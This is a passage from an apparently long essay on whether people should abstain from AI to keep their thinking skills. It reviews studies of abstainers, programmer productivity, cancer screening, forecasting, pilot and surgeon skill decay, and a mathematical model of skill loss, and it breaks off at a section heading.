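About 41% of the non-users were at least 65, compared with 16% of users, and 63.5% were women, compared with 46%. Participants volunteered, and 69% of them were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italian adults. Savoldi and colleagues think a more typical sample would show wider gaps. It might also contain a larger share of people who lack the skills to use AI, and so a smaller share of deliberate abstainers.

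This matters for autonomy because someone who can't use a chatbot hasn't chosen to do without it. They may keep the same skills as someone who chooses not to use one, but they have one fewer option. Teaching them to use AI would increase their control over their lives, even if some then decided not to use it.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of why people abstain on purpose. It covered 868 scientists who write programs for their research, mostly at American universities. About a quarter didn't regularly use AI for programming, and 210 of them explained why, some giving more than one reason.

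| Reason | Number of scientists (of 210) |
| --- | --- |
| Wanting to learn or to stay self-reliant | 45 |
| Ethical concerns, such as environmental harm and distrust of AI companies | 45 |
| Too little programming work to need it | 42 |
| No time saved | 41 |
| Errors in the code or the answers | 40 |
| Enjoying the work | 9 |

These scientists answered in the summer of 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since then. Those who avoided using it because it made errors or saved no time may have changed their minds. Others avoided it because they wanted to understand their own code. Better AI doesn't address that concern, and it is more tempting to use.

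Some people abstain from AI more for ethical reasons than to protect their own thinking. In *Why I don't use generative AI* (ionathan.ch, 2026), an academic objects first to giving more power to an industry that, in his view, uses it to cause harm. He says he is now in the minority at his workplace and admits he has no arguments that would persuade his colleagues. AAUP's *Principles for Refusing GenAI in education* (2026) combines both kinds of reason. Educators who sign it pledge not to use generative AI to mark work or design courses, and not to train students to replace their own intellectual effort with it. They also refuse to promote products built on models they consider unethically developed. Evidence that AI saves time would not answer these ethical objections.

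### Four days without a chatbot

Those scientists had mostly never come to rely on AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had. The researchers asked heavy users in South Korea to stop using chatbots and similar tools for four working days, and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Anyone who found this too hard could install browser extensions that blocked the tools. The researchers dropped one person who didn't follow the rules, which left ten, six of them students.

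The participants got through the four days partly by doing less. Some put tasks off until the study was over. Others accepted lower standards, like the graduate student who decided her English emails to her professor didn't have to be perfect. Several found web searches surprisingly tiring, and one worked overtime because finding materials took much longer than she had expected.

Some participants could not do parts of their work without AI, or thought they could not. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She also said she had little wish to learn. By the removal test, she depends on AI for coding, and her case looks like never-skilling.

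They also reported benefits. They understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and the results felt more like their own. Some asked other people for help, which they had been avoiding for fear of being a burden, and two found that help more useful than a chatbot's. Because they had time for fewer tasks, they had to decide which ones mattered. One graduate student concluded that she was a researcher, not a developer, and that learning to code wasn't worth her time, which she saw as a reason to go back to AI.

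Oh and colleagues studied only ten people, chosen because they relied heavily on AI, so the study can't show how common any of this is. Four days without AI also mainly shows the difficulty of switching. People who stopped for a year would probably get faster at searching and writing, and they couldn't keep postponing their work. They might also lose the sense of novelty that made unaided work feel rewarding.

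### Programmers who didn't want to work without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, learned by accident how reluctant some professionals are to give AI up while it was trying to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second study that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects.

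The developers first described each task they planned to do. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. This method works only if developers submit tasks regardless of how much they want AI for them. But when METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were holding some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers didn't want to take part at all if it meant doing half their work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

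| Study | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect. The true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

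The reluctance may also be due to lower pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who would put up with slow, unaided work for $150 might refuse it for $50. From its interviews, METR concludes that developers were reluctant mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the pay cut probably contributed. The pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the figures can't separate their effects, though running the study again at $150 would help.

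One developer's comment suggests that money wasn't the only factor. This person avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. At $50 an hour, such a task would have paid $1,000 without AI instead of $100 with it, but the developer still didn't want to risk having to work without AI. However, an experienced programmer may be able to earn more than $50 an hour elsewhere, so avoiding these tasks could still have made financial sense.

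Most of these developers had worked for years before AI tools existed, so they could probably still do the tasks without them. Their unwillingness to do so would also count as dependence if they would refuse even when AI was unavailable. METR's study can't show whether they would, because the developers knew they could do the same tasks with AI outside the study. The study did find that many skilled people now see working without AI as a serious drawback.

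### What a programmer gives up

Giving up AI has a gross cost and a net cost. The gross cost is the benefit AI would have added to a task. The net cost is that benefit minus the trouble of using AI. Suppose a chatbot would save a woman four hours a week on paperwork, but she would spend an hour and a half checking its work and half an hour fixing mistakes. Giving it up has a gross cost of four hours a week and a net cost of two. If she values the practice she gets from doing the paperwork herself, the net cost is lower still.

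Software developers who do without AI can produce much less than colleagues who use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. A developer there who abstained from AI would have produced about half as many changes as a typical colleague. But the value of the developers' work may have less than doubled, because people who know their employer is counting changes can split their work into smaller pieces.

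Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, suggests that much of the gain from AI in programming does not reach users. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. By these figures, a programmer without AI could do as little as 36% of the coding activity of a colleague with AI, but would still produce 77% as many releases. A company that refused AI would therefore release about a quarter less software, though its customers might hardly notice.

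These averages hide differences between people. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study of customer-support workers in which the less experienced gained most from AI, while the quality of the most skilled workers' output fell slightly. If other jobs are similar, experts lose little by doing without AI, while beginners lose more but also have the most to gain from practice.

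People may also lose less from going without AI in the long term than they do at first. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, research cited by Savoldi and colleagues found that programmers' output dropped until they found ways round the ban, so nobody learned how well they would have adapted to working without it.

### What a forecaster gives up

Forecasting is a useful test because everyone can see later who was right. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

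A team of elite forecasters could therefore ignore AI's forecasts and still be about as accurate as the best systems. A contest between people and machines doesn't test whether consulting those forecasts would make the team more accurate.

Everyone else would probably lose more by abstaining. Few people forecast as well as these professionals, and few can hire ten of them. Before borrowing money for her mother's care, the woman may want to know whether interest rates will rise. A good AI system would probably give her a better estimate than she could produce alone. She can make up much of the difference without using AI herself by looking up professional forecasts or financial market prices, although some of the forecasters and traders behind them will have used AI.

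Doing without AI is also becoming a bigger disadvantage. A forecaster who lost nothing by avoiding it in 2025 may lose a good deal in 2027 if AI keeps improving and people don't.

### When other people pay

If a programmer gives up AI, the disadvantages fall mostly on her, but if a doctor does, they may fall on patients. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a program scored the scans for risk, sent most of them to a single radiologist, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

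In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms. Without AI, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would find about 14 fewer cancers in that round of screening, and its radiologists would have to do far more readings.

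The harm to patients is probably smaller than one might expect from 14 missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues (The Lancet, 2026) counted the cancers diagnosed between a clear scan and the next one due. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers that AI helped detect might have been found at the next screening in time for treatment, and others might never have caused harm. The trial hasn't yet shown whether AI saves lives, but a clinic that refused to use it would still need to give its patients a good reason.

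Medical AI doesn't always help this much. Singh and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors with access to a chatbot diagnosed no better than doctors without it, even though the chatbot did well alone. They also cite a study of radiologists who did no better on average with AI predictions, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. On this evidence, patients whose doctors refused to consult a chatbot in 2024 were little worse off than patients whose doctors consulted one. But they might have been worse off than patients whose doctors knew how to use one well, and today's systems are much better.

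A doctor's own autonomy is a poor reason to give patients worse care. Someone may choose to write a clumsier letter because they value writing it themselves, but a patient whose radiologist prefers to work without AI hasn't agreed to a less accurate reading of their scan. If a doctor wants to avoid AI where it clearly improves results, patients should at least know and be able to go elsewhere.

The better argument for doctors sometimes working without AI is that later patients will need doctors who can. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of doctors were concerned that students and junior doctors would lose skills, though only 28% were as worried about themselves. This argument supports training and practice without AI where an experienced colleague or a program can catch the mistakes, but it doesn't support never using AI.

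The same distinction applies outside the medical profession. If the woman refuses to ask a chatbot about her mother's medicines and misses a dangerous combination that it would have flagged, the harm falls on her mother. She can reduce that risk by asking a pharmacist instead.

### Falling behind rivals

Some of the disadvantages of abstaining from AI exist only because other people use it. Suppose a scientist who doesn't use AI writes three papers a year, and AI lets her rivals go from three to nine. She still writes three good papers, but if a funder ranks applicants by number of papers, she may lose her grant.

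In Nature's poll of scientists, nearly 60% felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, although 48% felt negative about AI and only 30% felt positive. Law firms seem to be in a similar position. Bloomberg Law found that they adopted AI mainly because of competition, even though the gains in efficiency were modest. One of the Korean graduate students once thought using AI was cheating, but had come to believe that "you're the only one losing out if you don't".

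Scientists who do without AI appear to be at a disadvantage in their careers. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes an analysis by James Evans and colleagues of more than 40 million papers. Researchers who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research leaders almost 1.5 years earlier.

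These figures are a poor guide to what a scientist would lose by avoiding chatbots today. The papers span four decades, so most of the AI in them must have been older methods for analysing data. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign scientists to use AI. Those who adopt new methods early may be more ambitious or better funded, and would probably have published more anyway.

According to Physics World (2026), the same study found that AI raised individual scientists' productivity and impact but narrowed the range of subjects that scientists collectively study. A scientist who avoids AI and works on a neglected question might therefore help science while damaging her own career.

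Whether a loss from giving up AI is absolute or relative affects what can be done about it. If AI finds more cancers, giving it up means missing some of them, however many other people do the same. If it only helps applicants outdo each other, they could all give it up and lose nothing, but each has a reason to keep using it as long as the others do. Most private thinking, such as writing a letter to a brother, isn't under this pressure because nobody is competing.

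### The value of doing the thinking oneself

The abstainer's best reply is that these estimates of what abstainers lose count only what thinking produces, such as code, forecasts and diagnoses, when some of the value of thinking lies in doing it. Writing the letter to her brother helps the woman work out what she thinks, and he may value it partly because she spent an evening on it. A chatbot could write a better letter, but it would lack both of these benefits.

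In some work, the researcher's own thinking is part of the result. Tanisha Jowsey, a researcher featured in Nature's *Meet the academics refusing to use generative AI* (2026), rejects AI for reflexive qualitative research, in which scholars interpret interviews and other material partly through their own experience and examine how that experience shapes what they see. If a program did the interpreting, the result might be accurate and useful, but it would no longer be reflexive research.

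This is a good reply, and better AI doesn't weaken it. It also explains why the Korean participants could find four frustrating days worthwhile, and why liking to write code was reason enough for nine of the scientists to avoid AI.

But this reply justifies much less than total abstention. Few people find much value in filling in their own tax return, and if the woman spends an evening on hers, she can't spend it thinking about her mother. She might better protect the thinking she cares about by giving such tasks to AI. The reply is also weak when other people bear the consequences, since a patient gains nothing from a radiologist's satisfaction in working unaided.

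One practical advantage of total abstention is that the rule is simple. Someone who never uses AI doesn't have to decide whether to make an exception when she has a difficult letter to write late at night. If she knows she would keep making exceptions until she had abandoned the rule, that simplicity might be worth the extra work of doing tasks like her taxes without AI.

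## Which thinking should people keep for themselves, and how much practice does that take?

People have most reason to keep the skills that other skills depend on, the skills they need to check AI or take over from it, and decisions about their own values. They would lose little by letting many other skills fade. Three hours of practice a week could probably sustain between three and sixteen skills, depending on how quickly each one fades. That estimate relies on studies of surgeons and pilots, because there is little comparable research on everyday reasoning or writing.

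### Losses that matter little

Calculators are the usual example of a tool that people feared for no good reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses of calculator use in classrooms, one pooling the results of 79 studies and the other 54. Both found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. The paper treats it as an open question whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

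These results don't show that children can skip arithmetic, because teachers go on teaching mathematics while pupils use calculators. Adults who gave up long division at sixteen have probably become worse at it, but this hardly matters as long as they have a calculator and can estimate the answer well enough to catch typing errors. Someone who expects a restaurant bill of about £60 will notice a total of £600. The ability to estimate is worth keeping, and it takes much less practice than long division.

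How much a lost skill matters depends on what happens when the tool is missing or wrong. A driver who has followed a phone's directions for ten years may no longer be able to cross their own city without it. If the phone dies, they can follow road signs or ask someone, and they arrive late. The same loss could kill a walker in mountain fog, who has no signs to follow and nobody to ask.

People who use either tool also still make the more important decision themselves. A driver chooses where to go, but someone who asks a chatbot how to spend the summer may let it choose the destination too.

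### Five reasons to keep a skill

There are five main reasons to go on doing a mental task without AI:

- Other skills rest on it.
- People need it to check what AI produces.
- People need it when AI fails.
- It involves a choice about their own values.
- They find it worth doing for its own sake.

**Foundations.** *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes flying by hand as the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills. Reading is a similar foundation for most of what schools teach. But this reason for keeping a skill is easy to overuse, since many teachers believe their own subject underlies the others. Researchers can test such a claim by letting people stop practising the supposed foundation and seeing whether anything else suffers. The calculator studies came close to doing this, and problem-solving improved. Anthropic's trial with programmers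 points the other way, suggesting that people learn to find errors in code partly by writing it.

People who know a field are better at checking AI output. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites research in which workers with more experience in a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they spent their careers learning to recognize a good answer.

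The need to check AI's answers justifies keeping fewer skills than it seems to. Where a quick test exists, people can check an answer without being able to produce it. Human checking also doesn't always help. In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Singh and colleagues, people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone, especially when the AI was the better one. As AI improves, it therefore becomes more important to recognise when a system lacks information or is outside its field. A woman who remembers her mother's bad reaction to an anaesthetic can notice that a system lacks that information, even if she has no medical training.

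A skill is worth keeping as a fallback if AI might fail and the harm would come before anyone else could help. Pilots are in this position. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. After an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, the automatic system handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Investigators listed the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes. Someone whose chatbot fails while they are writing a wedding speech can usually wait an hour. Even in a profession that needs a fallback, not everyone has to keep the skill, since a hospital needs only some staff who can read scans unaided.

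**Values.** More accurate AI can't settle what a person should care about. *Doom Researching* (2026) separates three kinds of offloading. In "assistive" offloading, a researcher has AI convert a unit or find a reference. In "substitutive" offloading, AI summarises the literature so the researcher needn't read it. In "disruptive" offloading, AI determines which questions matter and what to conclude. The paper offers a framework rather than evidence of harm, but it helps show where the limit lies. The woman can have a chatbot summarise studies of the heart operation, as long as she draws the conclusion herself.

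This limit is hard to keep to because values affect many tasks that look purely factual. A summary that opens with survival rates and ends with quality of life suggests an order of importance. She could protect herself somewhat by writing down what matters to her and her mother before she reads the summary.

**Enjoyment and meaning.** Someone who likes crosswords has reason enough to solve them without AI, but their enjoyment isn't a reason for other people to do the same.

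Applied to ordinary tasks, the five reasons give results like these:

| Task | Best reason to keep it | Sensible choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long division | None for most adults | Let it fade |
| Estimating roughly how big an answer should be | Checking | Keep |
| Finding the way across a city | Failure, with mild consequences | Let it fade |
| Finding the way in the mountains | Failure, with serious consequences | Keep, if you go there |
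| Filling in a tax return | None for most people | Delegate |
| Following an argument | Foundation and checking | Keep |
| Deciding about a parent's operation | Values | Keep |
| Writing to a brother | Values and meaning | Keep, if it matters to you |

### One writing tool, two users

The right choice also depends on who is using the tool. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) argue that epistemic autonomy typically includes working things out for oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. They add that people can have each of these features to different degrees.

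They imagine someone called Agnes using Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. Even if it suggests the same comma both times, she has minimal autonomy when she uses it at age nine and a high degree of autonomy when she uses it as a professional editor, because by then she has the competence to judge its suggestions.

This seems right as a description of one moment, but it doesn't settle whether the child should use Grammarly. A nine-year-old can't judge her teacher's corrections either, and we don't usually think the teacher should stop. It matters more whether she learns the rule. If she reads why the comma belongs there, she may be able to place the next one herself, but if she just clicks "accept", she may never learn.

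The editor's position can also change. After ten years of accepting suggestions, she may have become more like the child without noticing. The five reasons therefore apply to a particular person at a particular time.

### The selection problem

People need judgment to choose what to delegate, and AI may weaken that judgment. Someone who has never learned to follow a statistical argument will struggle to decide whether she can do without that skill, because she doesn't know what she would use it for. Children are in this position with nearly every skill.

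Adults also misjudge what AI does for them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which tasks felt shorter with AI because they took less effort. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that users' immediate preferences may reveal little about whether an interaction strengthens or weakens their abilities over time. Bracker and van Woudenberg call one result "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while they become dependent.

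Better information would solve only part of the problem. Many people know they should practise a language, for example, but still don't. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Poulidis and colleagues (2025) in which learners asked for too much help even though they understood its long-term drawbacks.

These difficulties call for different remedies. People who misjudge their abilities can test themselves. If the woman writes one difficult letter in ten without AI, she will find out whether she still can, and she doesn't need a theory of which skills matter. People who give in to temptation need to set a rule beforehand, such as never using AI for family letters. Children need parents and teachers to choose for them. This means deferring to others, but a teacher, unlike a nine-year-old, has watched many children learn.

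Selective abstention can therefore still work despite the selection problem, at least for skills. The problem is more serious for values, because a person whose priorities have shifted can still pass every test of unaided performance. She has to start making decisions that depend on her values without AI before she sees any sign of loss.

### A model of output and skill

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, describe mathematically how AI can raise a worker's output at first and lower it later. In the April version of the paper, which they have since revised, the model has two equations:

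Output = (1 − u)S + [a + bS − gu]u

dS/dt = k[M(1 − u) − S]

Here u is the share of AI use, from 0 to 1, S is the worker's current skill, and M is her full skill. The number a measures what AI adds regardless of her skill, b measures how much more it adds if she is skilled, and g reduces the benefit of heavy use. The first part of the output equation is what she produces alone, and the second is what she produces with AI.

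In the second equation, skill moves towards M(1 − u) at a speed set by k. Someone who uses AI for half her work therefore ends up with half her full skill.

Suppose M = 1, b = 0.3 and g = 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real job. If a = 0.9 and a fully skilled worker starts using AI for half her work, her output rises from 1 to

0.5 × 1 + (0.9 + 0.3 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 1.05.

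When her skill has fallen to 0.5, her output is

0.5 × 0.5 + (0.9 + 0.15 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.725.

With k = 0.3 a year, a value Caosun and Aral often use, within seven months she would be producing less than she did without AI. The table compares this with the result for a stronger AI (a = 1.5).

| Strength of AI | Share of AI use | Output at first | Output in the long run | Skill left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
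| Either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| a = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.025 | 0.5 |
| a = 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0 |

A worker who cares only about long-run output should keep her skill if she has the weaker AI. But with the stronger one, she produces the most by using AI for everything, even after she has lost all her skill. Once AI is strong enough, people need a reason other than output to keep the skill.

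One such reason, which Caosun and Aral include, is that workers may value skill for itself, for instance because they like to understand things independently. In this example, the worker would be better off without AI if having her full skill were worth more than 0.3 to her, or 30% of what she produces alone.

The need for a fallback is a weaker reason to keep a skill if every failure does equal harm. AI would have to be unavailable about 23% of the time before a worker who never used it produced more on average than one who did. A fallback is therefore worth keeping mainly where a single failure could do great harm, as in a cockpit.

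#### Half use or a clear division?

With the same numbers, using AI moderately for everything may be a poor compromise. Suppose a worker has two equally important tasks that use separate skills, and a = 1.5. If she uses AI for half of each, her long-run output is 1.025 + 1.025 = 2.05, and she keeps half of each skill. If she uses AI for all of one task and none of the other, her output is 1.3 + 1 = 2.3, and she keeps one skill in full.

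This favours abstaining by task. But if b were above 0.8, so that AI added much more when the user was skilled, she would produce more by using AI for half of each task.

#### Who loses, and who decides

Caosun and Aral show that people who foresee a loss of skill may rationally accept it. Suppose a = 1.15, with the other numbers unchanged, and the worker uses AI for everything. Her output starts at 1.25, stays above 1 for about six years and then settles at 0.95. If she discounts future output by 10% a year, using AI for everything is still worth 2.5% more to her than never using it.

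She has more reason to complain if someone else decides for her. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The manager's choice leaves the worker with a skill of 0.75 instead of 0.86.

Beginners may lose the most. If AI helps skilled people less, the least skilled gain the most from it and use it most, so they also get the least practice. In another example, workers who start with less than about a third of full skill end up with none, while those who start above that point reach full skill. This result depends on the particular numbers chosen, but it supports the distinction between the child and the editor. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm where juniors have fewer tasks to learn from as AI covers more of them.

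An important limitation of the model, which Caosun and Aral acknowledge, is that it assumes using AI always reduces the build-up of skill. It therefore doesn't apply to cases like the Middlebury experiment, in which students learned more with AI. It also leaves out new skills that a worker might gain by using AI.

### Why reliable AI is hard to replace in an emergency

When AI fails less often, people have to take over less, but they also get less practice at doing the work themselves. If a worker does 1,000 tasks a year with a system that fails one time in ten, she has to do about 100 of them herself. If it fails one time in a thousand, she has to do about one, and she may not have done one since the year before.

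Singh and colleagues build this into a model of workers who are less productive than the AI when it works. A firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. Her skill holds steady if that share is

c / (fp + c),

where p is the chance that AI fails, f is the speed of learning and c is the speed of forgetting. In their numerical examples, f = 0.5 and c = 0.3. With those values, she has to stay involved in 57% of the work if AI fails 45% of the time, 92% if it fails 5% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time.

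Meanwhile, the firm has less reason to pay for this. In the version with a single employer, the firm aims for a lower level of worker skill as AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need the worker less often. If workers can leave for jobs that teach them more, firms have another reason to keep them involved, though this favours workers who are already fairly skilled.

The model probably understates the need for a fallback in dangerous work. It measures failures by lost revenue per task, so a fatal error counts no more than a late invoice. An airline needs pilots who can take over even if a failure that would kill 200 people happens only once in a million flights.

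The effect on practice also depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn best from a system that mostly works but sometimes fails. They also consider a case in which people learn only from being involved while AI is working, and the share needed to maintain skill would then be 37.5%, however reliable the AI was.

People can also practise by switching the AI off or simulating a fault, rather than waiting for it to fail. More reliable AI removes the practice that failures used to provide, so someone has to schedule practice sessions.

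### What pilots forget

Aviation has the longest experience of this problem. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, but had lost much more of their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

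In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active airline pilots who left much of the work of flying to automation. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours' experience, flew a Boeing 747 simulator while the researchers took away different systems.

Most of the 16 pilots could still fly well by hand, although only two ever practised with all the main flying aids off. Their navigation was much worse. All had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none had kept practising, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Nearly all could still operate the old equipment, so they mostly had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

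The researchers also secretly introduced faulty instruments and disabled the warnings. With a faulty altimeter, every pilot mentioned that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. With false airspeed readings, the kind of fault that preceded the Air France crash, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the alarm, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

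Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the navigation test made more errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills better. That is plausible, but tiredness on the day might by itself have caused both the wandering thoughts and the errors.

The study can't show how much skill each pilot had lost, because the pilots hadn't taken the same test years earlier and the study had no comparison group that flew without automation. The researchers also told the co-pilot not to point out mistakes, though a real co-pilot would. Still, the results match those of the 1971 experiment. They are bad news for chatbot users, who mostly hand over thinking rather than hand-eye skills.

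Practice did not always help. Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the tests, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and it recommends unexpected ones. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons, too, should maintain their ability to work without AI and have it tested periodically.

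Regulators encourage pilots to practise flying by hand but don't say how many hours they need. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asks airlines to encourage this practice when conditions permit, occasionally including whole departures and arrivals. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

EASA, the European regulator, agrees that constant automation doesn't maintain manual skill. But its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) is more cautious about extensive manual flying on normal flights, and its recommendations aren't mandatory. The caution is reasonable, because passengers bear some of the risk when a pilot practises on a real flight. Practising in a simulator avoids that risk. Similarly, a person can practise writing letters before she has an urgent one to write.

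### How quickly skills fade and return

Medical research gives some idea of how often people need to practise, though the intervals vary widely. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline four to six months after training, keyhole-surgery skills after six to eight months, and skill at inserting dialysis catheters after more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports a shorter interval of 11 weeks for medical students doing moderately difficult and difficult keyhole tasks.

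People can keep part of a skill even after it declines. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested beginners who had learned to stitch under a microscope. A year later, they had kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in quality. The figure for errors is very uncertain, with a likely range of 25% to 92%.

Regular practice can prevent the decline. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, people who kept practising keyhole surgery at home maintained their skills, and some results suggested improvement. Those who were supposed to stop got clearly worse. Most of them broke the rules by warming up just before the tests, so the true decline may have been larger than the measured one.

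We know less about experienced professionals. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that most studies looked at skill loss only as part of evaluating a training course. They relied heavily on simulations, and few tested senior doctors. People who have used a skill for twenty years may keep it longer than students who recently learned it.

Researchers also have little evidence on how quickly people recover a skill after relying on AI. Caosun and Aral's model implies that someone who stops using AI regains half the lost skill in about 2.3 years, but this figure follows from the value they chose for k. The microsurgery results suggest a faster recovery, since those beginners had lost only about a quarter to two-fifths of their gains after a year. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is also mildly encouraging, because it found no clear loss of skill once the AI was gone.

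Someone who never had the skill can't recover it this way. The Korean undergraduate who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT would have to learn to code from the beginning.

### What three hours a week can sustain

Suppose the woman sets aside three hours a week, or 156 hours a year, to do things without AI. How many skills she can maintain depends on how much practice each one needs:

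| Practice for each skill | Hours a year for each skill | Number of skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hours every 11 weeks | About 9.5 | 16 |
| One hour every two weeks | 26 | 6 |
| One hour every week | 52 | 3 |

The first row uses the shortest interval from the surgical studies, and the session lengths in every row are guesses. Some skills need more practice than others, so a mixture is more realistic. She could spend an hour a week on each of two demanding skills, such as writing and following arguments, and use the remaining hour to maintain about five others, such as estimating quantities or reading a map.

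These numbers could be too high. Reasoning may fade faster than stitching, as the pilots' results suggest, and "writing" may be several skills. The estimate also covers only keeping a skill, and learning one takes far longer.

Caosun and Aral's model is much more pessimistic. It predicts that the woman would end up with only 7.5% of her full skill if she did 37 hours of mental work a week with AI and three without it. With k = 0.3, the model also predicts that someone who stops practising altogether keeps 74% of her skill after a year, which is close to what the microsurgery beginners kept. But the 7.5% figure is probably too low, because the model assumes that long-run skill depends on the share of work done unaided. The home-practice study suggests that regular sessions can maintain a skill even if they take up a small part of the week.

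The woman can also practise on things she has to do anyway instead of inventing exercises. If a difficult letter takes her three hours alone and twenty minutes with a chatbot, writing it herself takes her two hours and forty minutes longer. That is nearly a week's practice time, but she also gets the letter written.

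## Can AI be used or designed so that people keep thinking?

People can use AI in ways that keep them thinking, at least for a while. In two good experiments, people who got hints from AI, or feedback on how they were using it, later did about as well on their own as people who had never had AI. There is less evidence that these methods make people better at thinking than they would have been without AI, and the longest of these tests lasted a school term. People can also usually avoid these methods by opening a chatbot that simply gives them the answer.

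The attraction is that ordinary use of AI would double as practice. The woman who sets aside three hours a week to work unaided would need fewer separate sessions if she also did some of the thinking in her other 37 hours. For the letter to her brother about their mother's operation, six methods might work like this:

| Method | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Answer first, then consult | She writes down her view of the operation, reads the chatbot's view, and decides whether to change hers |
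| Hints only | She asks what she has overlooked, and does the reasoning and writing herself |
| Delayed answer | The chatbot waits before showing its view, so she has time to form her own |
| Stated reason | She has to write down why she accepts a suggestion before she can use it |
| Questions and objections | The chatbot asks what matters most to her mother, or argues against the woman's view |
| Declining | The chatbot refuses to write the letter and suggests how she could start |

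Many studies of such methods measure only how well people perform while they are using the AI. Someone who learns to catch more of a chatbot's mistakes today may be no better at working without it next year.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

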